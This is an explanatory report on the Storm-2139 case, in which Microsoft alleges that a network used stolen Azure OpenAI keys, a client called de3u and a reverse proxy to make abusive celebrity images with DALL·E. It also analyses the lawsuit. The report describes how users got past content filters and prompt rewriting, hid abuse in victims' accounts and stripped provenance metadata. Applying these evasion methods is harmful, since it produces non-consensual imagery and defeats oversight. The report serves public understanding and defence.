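# Storm-2139: stolen Azure OpenAI keys and abusive image generation

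## What was Storm-2139, and what is it accused of doing?

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a loose international network of people. Microsoft accuses them of using stolen customer keys to run AI models on its cloud, bypassing the models' safeguards, and selling the access to others. Microsoft says some of the users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The company sued in December 2024 and named four defendants in February 2025. Nearly all public information about the network comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff, and most of it consists of allegations.

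The case began for Microsoft on a Friday afternoon in July 2024, when Phillip Misner, the head of its AI incident detection and response team, learned that someone had stolen a customer's access code for an image generator and was using it to make sexualized pictures of celebrities. According to a Microsoft feature from May 2025, Misner and his colleagues revoked the code, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board known for hateful material. The theft no longer looked isolated, and the security response expanded across the company.

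Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which named some of the previously anonymous defendants, alleges that the misuse began on 26 July 2024. That may be the day Microsoft noticed it. The company dates the plan to before July. It says the stolen credentials were used until September, and that this would have continued if it had not invalidated and replaced them.

### What a key gives access to

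Azure is Microsoft's cloud, a worldwide set of data centres whose computers and software other companies rent. Its Azure OpenAI Service lets customers run models built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2024 these included the GPT language models and DALL·E, which turns a written description into a picture. Azure has since retired DALL·E 3 in favour of newer image models, according to a reply to Herr92 (2026) on Microsoft's support forum. Customers must meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria and agree to a code of conduct that forbids sexually explicit content.

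A customer's software sends requests to the models over the internet through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for one program's requests to another. Each request must identify the customer. On most Azure services, the default way to do this is to include an API key, a random string of 52 letters and digits that is practically impossible to guess. But a key identifies an account, not a person, so someone who has a copy and knows the address of the customer's installation can send requests that appear to come from the customer, who is then billed for them.

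Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for running AI models with stolen credentials at the account holder's expense. The name refers to the large language models that thieves usually want. The practice was not new in July 2024. According to Kowatek's *Microsoft Sues Hacking Group Exploiting Azure AI for Harmful Content Creation*, the cloud security company Sysdig had drawn attention to such a campaign two months earlier, and the targets then included services from Anthropic, Amazon and Google as well as Azure. Microsoft's case also involves purpose-built software for making images, and how people used it.

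### Who took part

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a blog post of 27 February 2025, sorts Storm-2139's members into three groups. Creators wrote the tools, providers modified them and supplied them to users, and users made the images. The post included a chart of aliases and national flags. From that chart, SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Suspects in Lawsuit Against AI Hackers* lists creators in the United States and China (the Chinese one in Hong Kong), providers in Iran, Austria, Vietnam, the United Kingdom and the United States, and users in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Russia, Turkey and South America. These locations are where Microsoft believes the people behind the aliases are.

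The line between creators and providers is not firm. The chart lists the defendant from Iran as a provider, but Microsoft alleges in the amended complaint that this person controlled the source code of the program that users ran. In court, Microsoft divided the defendants more broadly, into "Infrastructure Provider Defendants" and end users.

The amended complaint covers thirteen people, six infrastructure providers and seven users. In a May 2025 feature, Microsoft counts sixteen, with the same six providers but ten users. Microsoft says its complaint accuses all ten users of making images that violated its terms of use.

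Microsoft's amended complaint gives a different account. It lists seven users and accuses four of them, whom Microsoft knows only by their aliases, of making harmful images. Microsoft alleges that the other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got into its systems unlawfully, but says they did not appear to have used the access for anything its terms forbid. The feature's figure of ten may come from the first complaint, which had ten anonymous defendants, or investigators may have found more users by May. The amended complaint is the safer source because it goes through the accused person by person and a lawyer signed it.

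It is unclear how far these people formed one organisation. In court, Microsoft alleges a racketeering enterprise, which it calls the "Azure Abuse Enterprise". *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's running list of its operations against cybercrime, lists the same case as FizzDogg, an "AI-abuse-as-a-service" provider. The concrete links in the amended complaint are weaker than these names suggest. Several of the accused had their own versions of the same reverse proxy, a server that passes requests and answers between users and a service. Microsoft also says that at least two defendants are known associates of one another.

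They also had different targets. Microsoft alleges that the defendant in Hong Kong adapted the proxy to work with Google's cloud and what appear to be stolen Google keys, and that the versions held by the defendants in Britain and Vietnam reached Azure and several other companies' AI services. All this is consistent with a single business, but about equally consistent with a community of people who knew each other's aliases and borrowed each other's code.

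### What the users made

Microsoft alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. In its feature, the company says the images showed celebrities, women and people of color, and that many were sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful. The sexual images of celebrities are non-consensual intimate imagery, a term that covers both genuine and synthetic images of real people. Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, says such abuse disproportionately affects women and girls, and that many victims' lives become a struggle to get an image out of circulation.

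The number of images has stayed vague. The original complaint of December 2024 put it at "thousands", as CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reported at the time, and that was still the figure the following May. The closest figure to a count is in the amended complaint, where Microsoft asks for damages on at least 2,500 instances of wilful circumvention. Those are acts of bypassing its access controls, so their number may not match the number of images.

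Microsoft kept the images and the prompts (the descriptions users typed in) out of its filings to avoid spreading them further, and it does not name the celebrities, to protect their privacy. Both decisions are easy to defend, but they mean the public has to rely on Microsoft's account of how many of the images were sexual and how many real people they showed. Microsoft says it has shared information about the images with the victims it knows of.

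### How access was sold

According to the amended complaint, the infrastructure providers sold the use of their tools, with detailed instructions for generating harmful content. Microsoft lists five people as the sellers but joins their names with "and/or", so it does not commit to any particular one. According to the company's February blog post, providers often offered different tiers of service at different prices.

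However, it does not give a price or the amount earned. At the start of 2025, Microsoft seems not to have known how the services made money. Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which investigates cybercrime and brings civil suits against it, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that a website the company had just seized would help it "decipher how these services are monetized".

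The only figures on the operation's size come from people who emailed Microsoft's lawyers after the court unsealed the first filings in January 2025. Several of them were suspected members of the network trying to blame other members. Microsoft published a screenshot of one email, whose sender described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and an enterprise that might be stealing millions from Azure. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes what seems to be the same message and reports that it pointed to a chat server offering Azure access for over $100.

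None of this is verified, and the sender was clearly not neutral. The sender also wrote, "The old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything ..." If that is right, the people Microsoft first sued and the people doing most of the selling were two separate groups, and the 3,500 users belonged to the second. The claim could also be false, written by a member of the first group to get the lawyers to look elsewhere. Microsoft's public material does not settle the question.

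### What a stolen key was worth

A stolen key was not worth much as a way to save money on images. Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, lists DALL·E 3 on Azure at $4.40 per hundred standard images and $8.80 per hundred high-definition images. That list postdates the events of 2024, but OpenAI's launch price for developers was similar, starting at $0.04 an image according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's Latest API Launches*. Ten thousand standard images would have cost about $400 at OpenAI's price or $440 on Azure, and the same number in high definition would have cost $880 on Azure.

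According to the tip, access cost over $100. A buyer who paid $100 would have had to make about 2,300 standard images before the stolen access became cheaper than legitimate access. It's unclear what the $100 bought, or for how long, but few people would buy stolen access just to save money on images.

They may have been paying partly for text. The Azure OpenAI Service also offers the GPT models, and heavy use of those can cost far more than images do. There is a hint of this in the amended complaint, where Microsoft values the services taken at more than $5,000. At 4.4 cents each, $5,000 pays for about 114,000 standard images, or 57,000 in high definition, far more than "thousands". Microsoft also complains that the defendants used up tokens its customers had paid for, and tokens are the units by which it bills for text. But $5,000 is the minimum loss for this kind of claim under the Computer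 Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and Microsoft does not itemise the figure, so it may only be stating that its loss met the minimum.

Using a stolen key was also attractive because the account belonged to somebody else. Someone with a stolen key did not have to apply to Microsoft, give a name and contact details, or accept a code of conduct. When Microsoft's monitoring confirms a pattern of abuse, the company normally emails the customer and may suspend the customer's access if the abuse continues. With a stolen key, that warning goes to the victim of the theft, and a thief who loses access can switch to another stolen key if one is available.

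### How the keys were taken

Microsoft has been more cautious in court than in public about where the keys came from. In January 2025 Masada wrote of exposed credentials "scraped from public websites", meaning that someone had used a program to collect them from the web. The 27 February blog post refers to "public sources". According to the May feature, the keys belonged to Azure customers who had left them exposed on "a public platform".

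A common way to lose a key is to write it into an application's source code, then publish the code and forget the key is there. Microsoft describes in the amended complaint how thieves build tools to search code repositories for keys exposed this way.

Yet in the same document Microsoft does not say that this happened here. It told the court that "the precise manner in which Defendants obtained all of the API Keys" is unknown, though it believes they engaged in systematic theft from multiple customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* quotes the same sentence from the original complaint, so Microsoft had not changed it after two more months of investigation. TechRadar also describes the program that users ran as a tool for stealing keys, but in Microsoft's account it only used keys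 that someone had already stolen. Microsoft filed the amended complaint on 27 February, the same day it said in a blog post that the keys came from public sources.

The word "all" allows both versions to be true, since some keys may have come from public code and others from a source Microsoft could not trace. Microsoft notes that thieves can also steal keys from private systems during a data breach, and that at least one defendant has been active on a website that trades in breached data. This is suggestive at most, because it does not connect any particular key to a particular breach.

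By May, Microsoft had dropped the reservation from its public account. Investigators may have learned more by then, but the feature gives no new evidence of how the thieves got the keys and does not identify the platform. How they got them determines how much the customers are to blame. Microsoft's guidance tells customers to check code for live keys before publishing it, so a company that left a key in public view had ignored a plain warning, while one whose private systems were broken into may have followed that advice fully.

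## How did stolen keys open the image generator, and why did the safeguards not stop it?

A stolen key is not much use to someone who cannot program, because it has to be sent in a request in the exact format Azure expects, with the address of the customer's installation and the name of the model running there. Microsoft alleges in the amended complaint that the defendants built two programs to handle this. One, called de3u, ran on the user's computer, and the other, the reverse proxy, ran on a server between de3u and Azure.

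### The path of one request

De3u gave users a simple form and turned what they entered into a correctly formatted DALL·E request, which has fields for the description of the picture, the number of images, the style and the quality. The defendants allegedly built it from an open-source package and put the code on a public page so that visitors could run it without setting up a web server.

The program sent each request to the proxy, which read it and forwarded it to one of a list of Azure addresses. The request travelled through a tunnel, a private connection run by the internet company Cloudflare. When it reached Azure, it contained a stolen key and the matching details of the customer's installation, so it looked like a request from the customer's own software. Microsoft says the two programs filled in these details between them, but does not say which one held the keys. The proxy is more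 likely, because a seller who gave every user the keys would soon lose control of them.

Azure then checked the key, ran its safety checks and made the picture. It returned a web address for the picture and the prompt it had actually used. Azure is supposed to send such responses only to an address the customer has specified, but according to Microsoft the two programs got round that restriction. The proxy fetched the picture, saved a copy on an Amazon cloud server in Virginia, logged the prompt and sent the result back to the user. If Azure refused the request, the proxy logged the refusal.

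The users needed no Azure account or programming skill, and they never dealt with Microsoft directly. Microsoft says in its May 2025 feature that the proxy hid the activity. But users had to trust whoever ran the proxy with a record of their requests, and the saved pictures were on a computer that an American court could easily reach. A Microsoft spokesperson told CyberScoop in January 2025 that the company had secured early access to evidence and the preservation of anything stored where the infrastructure was hosted.

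The model behind the proxy was the same one that paying customers used. The technical account in the complaint describes changes only to the requests sent to it and the answers it returned, although Microsoft wrote in its February blog post that the network "altered the capabilities" of AI services, which could suggest that somebody tampered with the models.

### Approval and sign-in

In July 2024, the Azure OpenAI Service was open only to approved enterprise customers and partners, according to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*. Applicants had to fill in a registration form and declare every intended use, and Microsoft vetted them. (Microsoft has since dropped registration for most customers.) This kind of vetting keeps out people who would misuse the service and gives Microsoft someone to hold responsible. But Microsoft vetted the company, and then treated any request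 made with that company's key as coming from the company.

Customers could use a token instead of a key. Tokens come from Microsoft Entra ID, which manages the identities of people and programs and, unlike a shared key, can tie activity to a particular person or program. A key gives access to the customer's whole installation, and Microsoft warns that keys "can't be scoped to specific users or actions". A thief who stole a key from a program that only summarised documents could use it to make pictures, provided the customer had set up DALL·E in the same installation.

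In the complaint, Microsoft quotes guidance that advised customers to use keys only behind a firewall and where disclosure of data is not a risk, and to switch to Entra ID for production work or else replace keys regularly. This counts somewhat against the customers whose keys were stolen, but one of the quoted passages warns about unauthorised use of "your search service", so Microsoft seems to have taken it from the instructions for a different Azure product. A company that relied on a key had also kept to Azure's usual default, even though it had ignored some advice.

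Anyone using a stolen key could also bypass any safeguards the customer had built. Microsoft's code of conduct requires customers to put strong technical limits on their applications' inputs and outputs, and to watch for fraudulent users. For example, a furniture shop might let visitors generate pictures of sofas and reject every other request. That limit is in the shop's own software, so someone with the shop's key can avoid it by sending requests straight to Azure. Microsoft does not make this point in the complaint, but it follows from how the service works.

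### Filters and rewritten prompts

Azure's content filters apply to requests made with a stolen key just as they do to the customer's own. The filters are separate AI models that check both the prompt and the finished image for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They rate what they find as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and Azure blocks anything at or above a set threshold.

Microsoft's documentation described strict filters for DALL·E. In October 2024, its *Default content safety policies* set the threshold at "low" for images in all four categories, compared with "medium" for text. Under Microsoft's current definitions, "low" in the sexual category includes merely suggestive images. If the levels meant the same in 2024, the default settings should have stopped images much milder than the ones Microsoft describes. Azure also ran a separate check for depictions of public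 figures. OpenAI says it had removed the most explicit material from DALL·E's training data and taken steps to prevent photorealistic faces of real people.

Microsoft says users got images past the safeguards by rewording refused requests and sharing what worked, and that it has since addressed these techniques. It also alleges that de3u helped by reporting when Azure had rejected a prompt for breaking its content policy. Such notices are routine, since Azure tells every customer when it has blocked something, and developers need to know why their software has failed. But customers who keep testing the limits may lose their accounts, and these users were risking someone else's when they entered what investigators say were thousands of malicious prompts.

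Many people used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, which could itself refuse a request. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 requests to an early version, in which public figures appeared in about 3,500 images, or less than 2.6%. In response, OpenAI had ChatGPT refuse more requests, extended its list of blocked names and added a filter to remove generated pictures of public figures. Requests through Azure's API do not pass through ChatGPT, so only the other safeguards could block them.

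One safeguard was automatic rewriting. By default, Azure revised every DALL·E prompt before making the picture, to reduce risks such as depictions of public figures and deceptive images of political candidates. This could make a risky request harmless without refusing it. Microsoft alleges that the defendants designed de3u "to try to prevent" this revision, but does not say how often they succeeded. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the software and how much to the users' persistence.

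### Abuse monitoring

A filter checks one request at a time, so it can miss a person who is refused fifty times and succeeds on the fifty-first. Azure's abuse monitoring is meant to catch that person. It classifies prompts and outputs by type and severity, then looks for patterns in a customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears and how serious it is. An authorised Microsoft employee may review what the system flags. Microsoft sends its warning email only after the employee has confirmed enough abuse, and the customer then usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem.

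Azure kept prompts and generated content for review for up to 30 days, in a separate store for each customer's installation. People did the reviewing in the summer of 2024. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* records that language models became the default reviewers that November, with humans stepping in when necessary.

All of this assumes that the person using an account is authorized to use it. When someone uses a stolen key, their prompts go into the victim's store and count towards the victim's record. In a busy account, those prompts may be a tiny share of the traffic. The proxy's list of Azure addresses could have made them harder to notice by spreading the abuse over several customers, so that less of it appeared in each account. Microsoft does not allege that the defendants used the list for this purpose.

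The customer whose key was stolen may first learn of the theft from the bill or the warning email. The email is useful if someone there reads it and understands that the company itself is not the abuser. But the key keeps working until the customer or Microsoft replaces it. A slide presentation on the case published by NCSL, the association of American state legislatures, gives the number of compromised keys as 379.

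It is unclear whether abuse monitoring alerted Microsoft to the misuse, or how long the misuse had gone on before Microsoft noticed. The first date the company alleges, 26 July, was a Friday, as was the day of discovery in the feature, so it may well be the day Microsoft noticed. In any account with ordinary monitoring, investigators could have used stored prompts to look back as far as late June, yet Microsoft does not date any particular misuse to the weeks before 26 July. This is weak evidence that it caught the problem early.

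### Could a thief inherit weaker safeguards?

Some customers had non-default settings. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, all customers could change the severity at which the filters blocked content. Turning filters off required approval, which in July 2024 was available only to customers and partners who worked with a Microsoft account team. Some customers with sensitive data could also get permission to modify abuse monitoring. If they turned it off, Azure did not store their prompts and outputs. Microsoft says there is no human review for customers with modified monitoring, and that detection may be less accurate as a result.

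These permissions exist for legitimate reasons, such as a hospital not wanting Microsoft's employees to read its patients' records. But the filter settings a customer applies to the models in its own installation stay the same no matter who sends the request. Someone with a stolen key would presumably get whatever settings the customer had chosen, including any looser filters or exemption from human review.

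This is an inference from Microsoft's documentation. The company does not allege in its amended complaint that any of the stolen keys came from a customer with looser settings. It says the users kept rewording their prompts, which they would have had no reason to do if the filters were off. This suggests that they did not rely mainly on accounts with looser settings, though some of the 379 keys may have opened accounts that were easier to abuse.

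### Tracing the images

Azure also attached provenance metadata to every image so that pictures could be identified after they were made. The metadata used a format called Content Credentials, created by C2PA, a standards body of which Microsoft is a founding member. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares the metadata to a tamper-evident packet that travels with a file. According to Microsoft, Azure's version states that the image is AI-generated and includes the name of the system that made it and a timestamp. It also has a digital signature that traces back to the Azure OpenAI Service, so it would be difficult to falsely mark a picture as coming from Azure.

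Microsoft says the credentials helped investigators trace many of the images they found to Azure. This was useful because many other programs can make sexual images of celebrities, including some that run on a home computer with no filters. None of the three fields identifies the customer whose key was used. The timestamp could in principle help investigators find the matching request in Azure's 30-day store, but Microsoft does not say whether they did this. The metadata also contains Microsoft's trademark, the basis for one of the company's legal claims.

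The copies saved on the Virginia computer still had their credentials, according to the complaint. But the defendants' system could also replace an image's original metadata with its own. The signature does not prevent this. It lets software detect changes to the credentials, but removing them also removes the signature, and missing credentials prove nothing because most pictures never had any. An invisible watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture, and OpenAI now uses one alongside the metadata.

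Microsoft has not said how often users stripped the metadata. It could use Content Credentials to trace only the images that still had them, so that evidence would under-represent users who removed the metadata before posting.

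## Whom did Microsoft sue, on what grounds, and with what result?

After Microsoft replaced the stolen keys, the people accused of using them still had their software and at least one working website. On 19 December 2024, the company sued ten of them in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Microsoft listed them as Does, the placeholder American courts accept for unidentified defendants. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft believed at least three were providers of the service and the others were users.

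### The seizure and the reaction

The case began under seal so that the defendants could not learn of it and move the website or delete its records. The court granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can issue before hearing the other side, and Microsoft used it to take over the website's domain. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company could now redirect the site's traffic to a "sinkhole", a server where its investigators could study it. The court also issued a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends.

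In a podcast episode about another case, The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Inside Microsoft’s Global Operation to Disrupt Lumma Stealer’s 2,300-Domain Malware Network* (2025), two members of the Digital Crimes Unit described how such seizures work. Microsoft obtains an order requiring the registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of addresses with a particular ending, to transfer the domain. Because the registry is not a defendant, the judge relies on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts compel outsiders to help.

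The filings became public on 10 January 2025, the date of the news story in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft was watching the network's chat channels and saw members speculate about who the Does were. Some members posted the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, sometimes with photographs.

The lawyers received emails from people blaming others in the network. One, dated the day after the unsealing, named an alias that Microsoft later attributed to its British defendant. The sender of the longer tip, about a proxy with more than 3,500 users, pointed to the people now accused in Britain and Vietnam, calling them "the real enterprise unlike the other group you are looking for", according to CyberScoop.

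Microsoft named both of them less than seven weeks later. The tips may have led Microsoft to them or only confirmed its existing suspicions. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* supports the second possibility, because it reports Microsoft saying that all six people it had identified by then were among the original ten Does. But Microsoft's amended complaint matches only two of those six to an original Doe number, and neither is the defendant in Britain or the one in Vietnam.

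### The four named defendants

In the amended complaint of 27 February 2025, Microsoft makes these allegations:

- Arian Yadegarnia, of Iran, controlled the source code of de3u, the page that distributed it, and stolen Azure keys.
- Alan Krysiak, of the United Kingdom, had access to stolen credentials, proxy domains and a version of the proxy.
- Phát Phùng Tấn, of Vietnam, had access to and control over stolen credentials, proxy domains and another version of the proxy.
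- Ricky Yuen, of Hong Kong, maintained the version of the proxy built for Google's cloud.

Microsoft attributes the Iranian defendant's name to "investigation and discovery" and doesn't explain how it matched the other three names to aliases. Its blog post includes a screenshot of forum users guessing at the Iranian defendant's first name, which would be weak evidence on its own.

Microsoft had also identified a person in Illinois and another in Florida, but said it withheld their names to avoid interfering with potential criminal investigations. The Record described those investigations as pending, which goes further than Microsoft's wording.

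The person in Illinois was Doe 2 in the original complaint. Microsoft dropped its claims against this person without prejudice, so it can sue them again. Its reason was to avoid "potential entanglements" between a civil and a criminal case. Someone facing both can refuse to testify in the civil case for fear of self-incrimination, or use the evidence exchanged there to learn what prosecutors might have. Judges often pause the civil case for these reasons. Microsoft still lists the person as a member of the alleged racketeering enterprise.

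That left twelve people: the four named defendants, an unnamed provider in Austria and seven users. The amended complaint's title page omits the unnamed provider, although Microsoft brings every claim in the complaint against this person.

### The seven claims

All seven claims are for harm to Microsoft. The people shown in the images are not parties, and none of the claims depends on harm to them. Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer whose name is on the complaint, said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that sometimes no civil statute fits a case and the company has to be "somewhat creative" with older kinds of claim.

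| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | Entering Azure's computers without authorisation, causing damage and loss | Providers in Iran, Britain, Vietnam and Austria; all seven users |
| Circumvention under copyright law | Getting past the controls on access to Microsoft's copyrighted software | Providers in Iran, Britain, Vietnam and Austria; all seven users |
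| Trafficking in circumvention tools | Supplying technology designed to get past those controls | All five providers, including the one in Hong Kong |
| False designation of origin | Making or distributing harmful images with Microsoft's trademark in their metadata | Providers in Iran, Britain, Vietnam and Austria; four users |
| Racketeering | Running an enterprise through a pattern of wire fraud and access device fraud | All five providers; four users |
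| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with Microsoft's computers | Providers in Iran, Britain, Vietnam and Austria; all seven users |
| Tortious interference | Disrupting Microsoft's contracts by using up customers' funds | Providers in Iran, Britain, Vietnam and Austria; all seven users |

The three users whom Microsoft does not accuse of making prohibited images still face the computer fraud claim, because that claim concerns unauthorized access rather than what someone did afterwards.

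The defendant in Hong Kong faces only the trafficking and racketeering claims. This fits Microsoft's account, in which this person's only described version of the proxy was built to use Google's cloud, so Microsoft alleges no break-in at Azure. But it also makes the trafficking claim harder to support, because Microsoft has to show that the technology was meant to get past Microsoft's own controls.

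### Is it hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids entering a computer "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Act and held that a police sergeant did not violate it when he used a valid login to look up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. The Court described the test as whether the gates to a computer, or to a part of it, are up or down for that person.

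A stolen key fits this test well, because neither Microsoft nor the customer had given the thief access. A working key does not authorize the thief to use the service, just as a stolen door key gives a burglar no right to enter.

The case is harder if a paying customer gets around the content filter by rewording a refused prompt until Azure makes a forbidden picture. The customer has broken the code of conduct but was allowed to send requests to the model, so this looks more like the sergeant's misuse of a database than like a break-in. Microsoft could reply that the filter is a technical barrier and not just a rule, but it does not need to win that argument here if it can prove the defendants used stolen keys.

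Microsoft's computer fraud claim relies on a provision that requires both "loss" and "damage", and damage may be harder to show. Loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion, and Microsoft says its staff and outside lawyers spent months on the investigation. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, which making unwanted pictures does not obviously do. Microsoft could argue that the defendants used up capacity its customers had paid for, but the claim does not spell this out.

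### Is a content filter a lock?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The usual example is breaking the encryption on a film. Microsoft says the works here are its own software, including the programs that route requests and filter content, and that its key system controls access to them. It says the defendants also circumvented the filters.

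Under the statute, a measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A system that requires a key fits this definition. But courts have disagreed about whether using somebody else's valid credentials is circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal judge in New York decided that it was not, because the intruder had used the credentials in the normal way, only without permission. A California court declined to follow that reasoning in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010). The use of stolen keys, Microsoft's strongest fact under the hacking law, therefore may not count as circumvention under copyright law.

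The filter fits the definition less well. It requires no password or other permission, and lets through any request it classifies as acceptable. It is also unclear what copyrighted work someone reaches by getting past it. A blocked request has already run through Microsoft's routing and filtering programs. Rewording it mainly gets the user a picture, and Microsoft does not claim copyright in the pictures.

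Two recent decisions are relevant here, though neither involved a case like Microsoft's. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office considered an exemption from section 1201 for researchers who test AI models for bias and other faults. It recommended against the exemption, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. This suggests that bypassing a platform's restrictions is not automatically circumvention, but the Office was deciding on an exemption and its view does not bind a court.

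The other is the December 2025 ruling in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*. Ziff Davis, a publisher, argued that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring its robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that automated programs are asked not to visit. The judge dismissed that claim because such a file is only a request and cannot keep a program out. Microsoft could argue that its case is different because Azure's filter does block things, but it would still have to show that the filter blocks access to Microsoft's software.

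### Was it a racketeering enterprise?

Microsoft brought the racketeering claim under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law against organised crime that also lets private parties sue. RICO is useful to Microsoft because it allows one case to cover toolmakers, sellers and users. Speaking about another case on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Boscovich said, "we don't have to prove that they know each other", only that they acted to further a common purpose.

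That may be a little generous. In *Boyle v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an informal enterprise needs a purpose, relationships among its members and enough time to pursue that purpose. The members don't all have to have met, but something has to connect them. Shared code and a supply chain from provider to user could be enough, though the unverified tip about two separate groups weighs against that.

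Microsoft must also show a pattern of crimes. In *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989), the Supreme Court held that crimes spread over a few weeks or months are not a pattern unless they also threaten to continue. Microsoft dates the alleged access device fraud, here the use of and trade in stolen credentials, from 26 July to 18 August 2024. Its main dates for wire fraud run to 17 September, so the whole period is less than eight weeks. Microsoft also alleges related communications until "at least January 2025 DATE", where "DATE" is apparently an unfilled placeholder, but this would extend the period to only about half a year.

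The claim therefore depends on the threat of further crimes. Microsoft says the defendants had done similar things before and would probably resume if they got new keys. It also expects the case to produce evidence of fraud before and after the dates it gives. This argument is reasonable if the defendants were running a business, because under *H.J. Inc.* a group that exists to commit crimes can pose a continuing threat even when its known crimes were brief. The argument is weaker against a user who made pictures for a few weeks and sold nothing.

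Judges have accepted similar claims at an early stage. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York found that Google was likely to succeed with computer fraud and racketeering claims against the unnamed operators of a network of infected devices. The judge was ruling on a preliminary injunction, which requires less proof than a final judgment.

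### The trademark and Virginia claims

The false designation claim is unusual because the metadata is accurate. Azure made the images and added Microsoft's name to their metadata. Microsoft argues that people could wrongly conclude that it sponsored or approved of the images, and that the association tarnishes a famous trademark. But most viewers never look at metadata, and images would not support the claim if the defendants had stripped their metadata.

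Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property. The same Virginia court applied the claim to computers in 1998, when it ruled for America Online against a sender of bulk email. Microsoft alleges that the defendants burdened its computers and made them less valuable to the company and its customers.

Virginia law normally requires a plaintiff claiming tortious interference to show that the defendant caused someone to break or end a contract. Microsoft says the defendants made it harder for it and its customers to perform their contracts by draining the customers' accounts, but it does not identify a customer who broke or cancelled one.

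### What Microsoft could recover

A company suing under section 1201 can ask for a fixed sum per violation instead of its actual losses. Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It asks for the same on the trafficking claim, which would bring the total to between $1 million and $12.5 million, though a court might refuse to count the same conduct twice.

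The figure of 2,500 is also harder to justify for trafficking. The statute allows damages for that violation for each device, product, offer or service, so one would expect a count of tools or sales. Microsoft gives no such count and uses the number from the other claim.

These fixed sums matter because the images normally cost so little. At the Azure list price, 2,500 standard images would have cost $110. Microsoft's investigation surely cost far more. The company also asks for the defendants' profits, punitive damages and, under RICO, three times its proven losses plus lawyers' fees, but it gives no total for any of these.

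### Why Virginia?

Microsoft is based in Washington State and most of the defendants appear to live abroad, so Microsoft has to explain why a court in Virginia has power over them. It points to the registries for .org and .net addresses and the Amazon server that stored copies of the images, all of which are in Virginia.

The registries are the weaker part of the argument. Millions of people have .org or .net addresses, and few of them know that this connects them to Reston, Virginia. The .org address in this case was a page on a public site where anyone can post text, so the defendants had not registered the domain. The server is a better link, at least for whoever set it up, because Microsoft alleges that they deliberately configured their system to send the images there.

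As a fallback, Microsoft can rely on a federal rule that allows a federal claim against a foreign defendant who is beyond the reach of every state's courts, if the defendant's dealings with the United States as a whole are sufficient. The alleged use of Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare services would count towards those dealings.

Microsoft (2019) had already relied on domains registered in Virginia in a suit in the same court against two unnamed people it linked to North Korean espionage. Nobody objected to the magistrate judge's recommendation in Microsoft's favour, and the judge adopted it in an *Order* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2021). The judge granted a permanent injunction and a default judgment, which is a win against an opponent who has not responded. The argument therefore looks workable in that court, but nobody was there to contest it.

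### The state of the case

No judgment, dismissal, defence or criminal charge in the Storm-2139 case is publicly known. The latest public status comes from Microsoft's list of its operations against cybercrime, whose newest entry dates from June 2026. Microsoft reports nothing after the court-ordered seizure in this case. It reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other cases in the list, so it would probably have mentioned similar news here.

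In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad. A referral only passes evidence to investigators. Prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges, and an investigation can remain secret for years.

If the defendants do not appear in court, the civil case will probably end in a default judgment. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a notice to unnamed defendants in a later case, shows the procedure. Microsoft served the court papers electronically and told the defendants they had 21 days to respond or risk losing by default. The closest parallel is Microsoft's 2023 suit against alleged sellers of fraudulent Microsoft accounts in Vietnam. The named defendants never appeared, and the case file at the US District Court for the Southern District of New York contains a default judgment order.

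Microsoft would have trouble collecting such a judgment from someone in Iran or Vietnam, but an injunction could help it seize more domains through American registries. In a default, the judge generally treats the alleged facts as true and decides only whether they amount to a violation of the law. The court might therefore never test whether Microsoft correctly identified the four named defendants, and no one would be there to argue the objections about filters and racketeering.

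## What does the case teach about preventing such misuse?

Even a complete win in court would do little to protect other customers who leave a key in public view. Customers and cloud providers can act earlier than the courts, and most of the measures that would have hindered this network already existed in July 2024.

### Keeping keys out of public code

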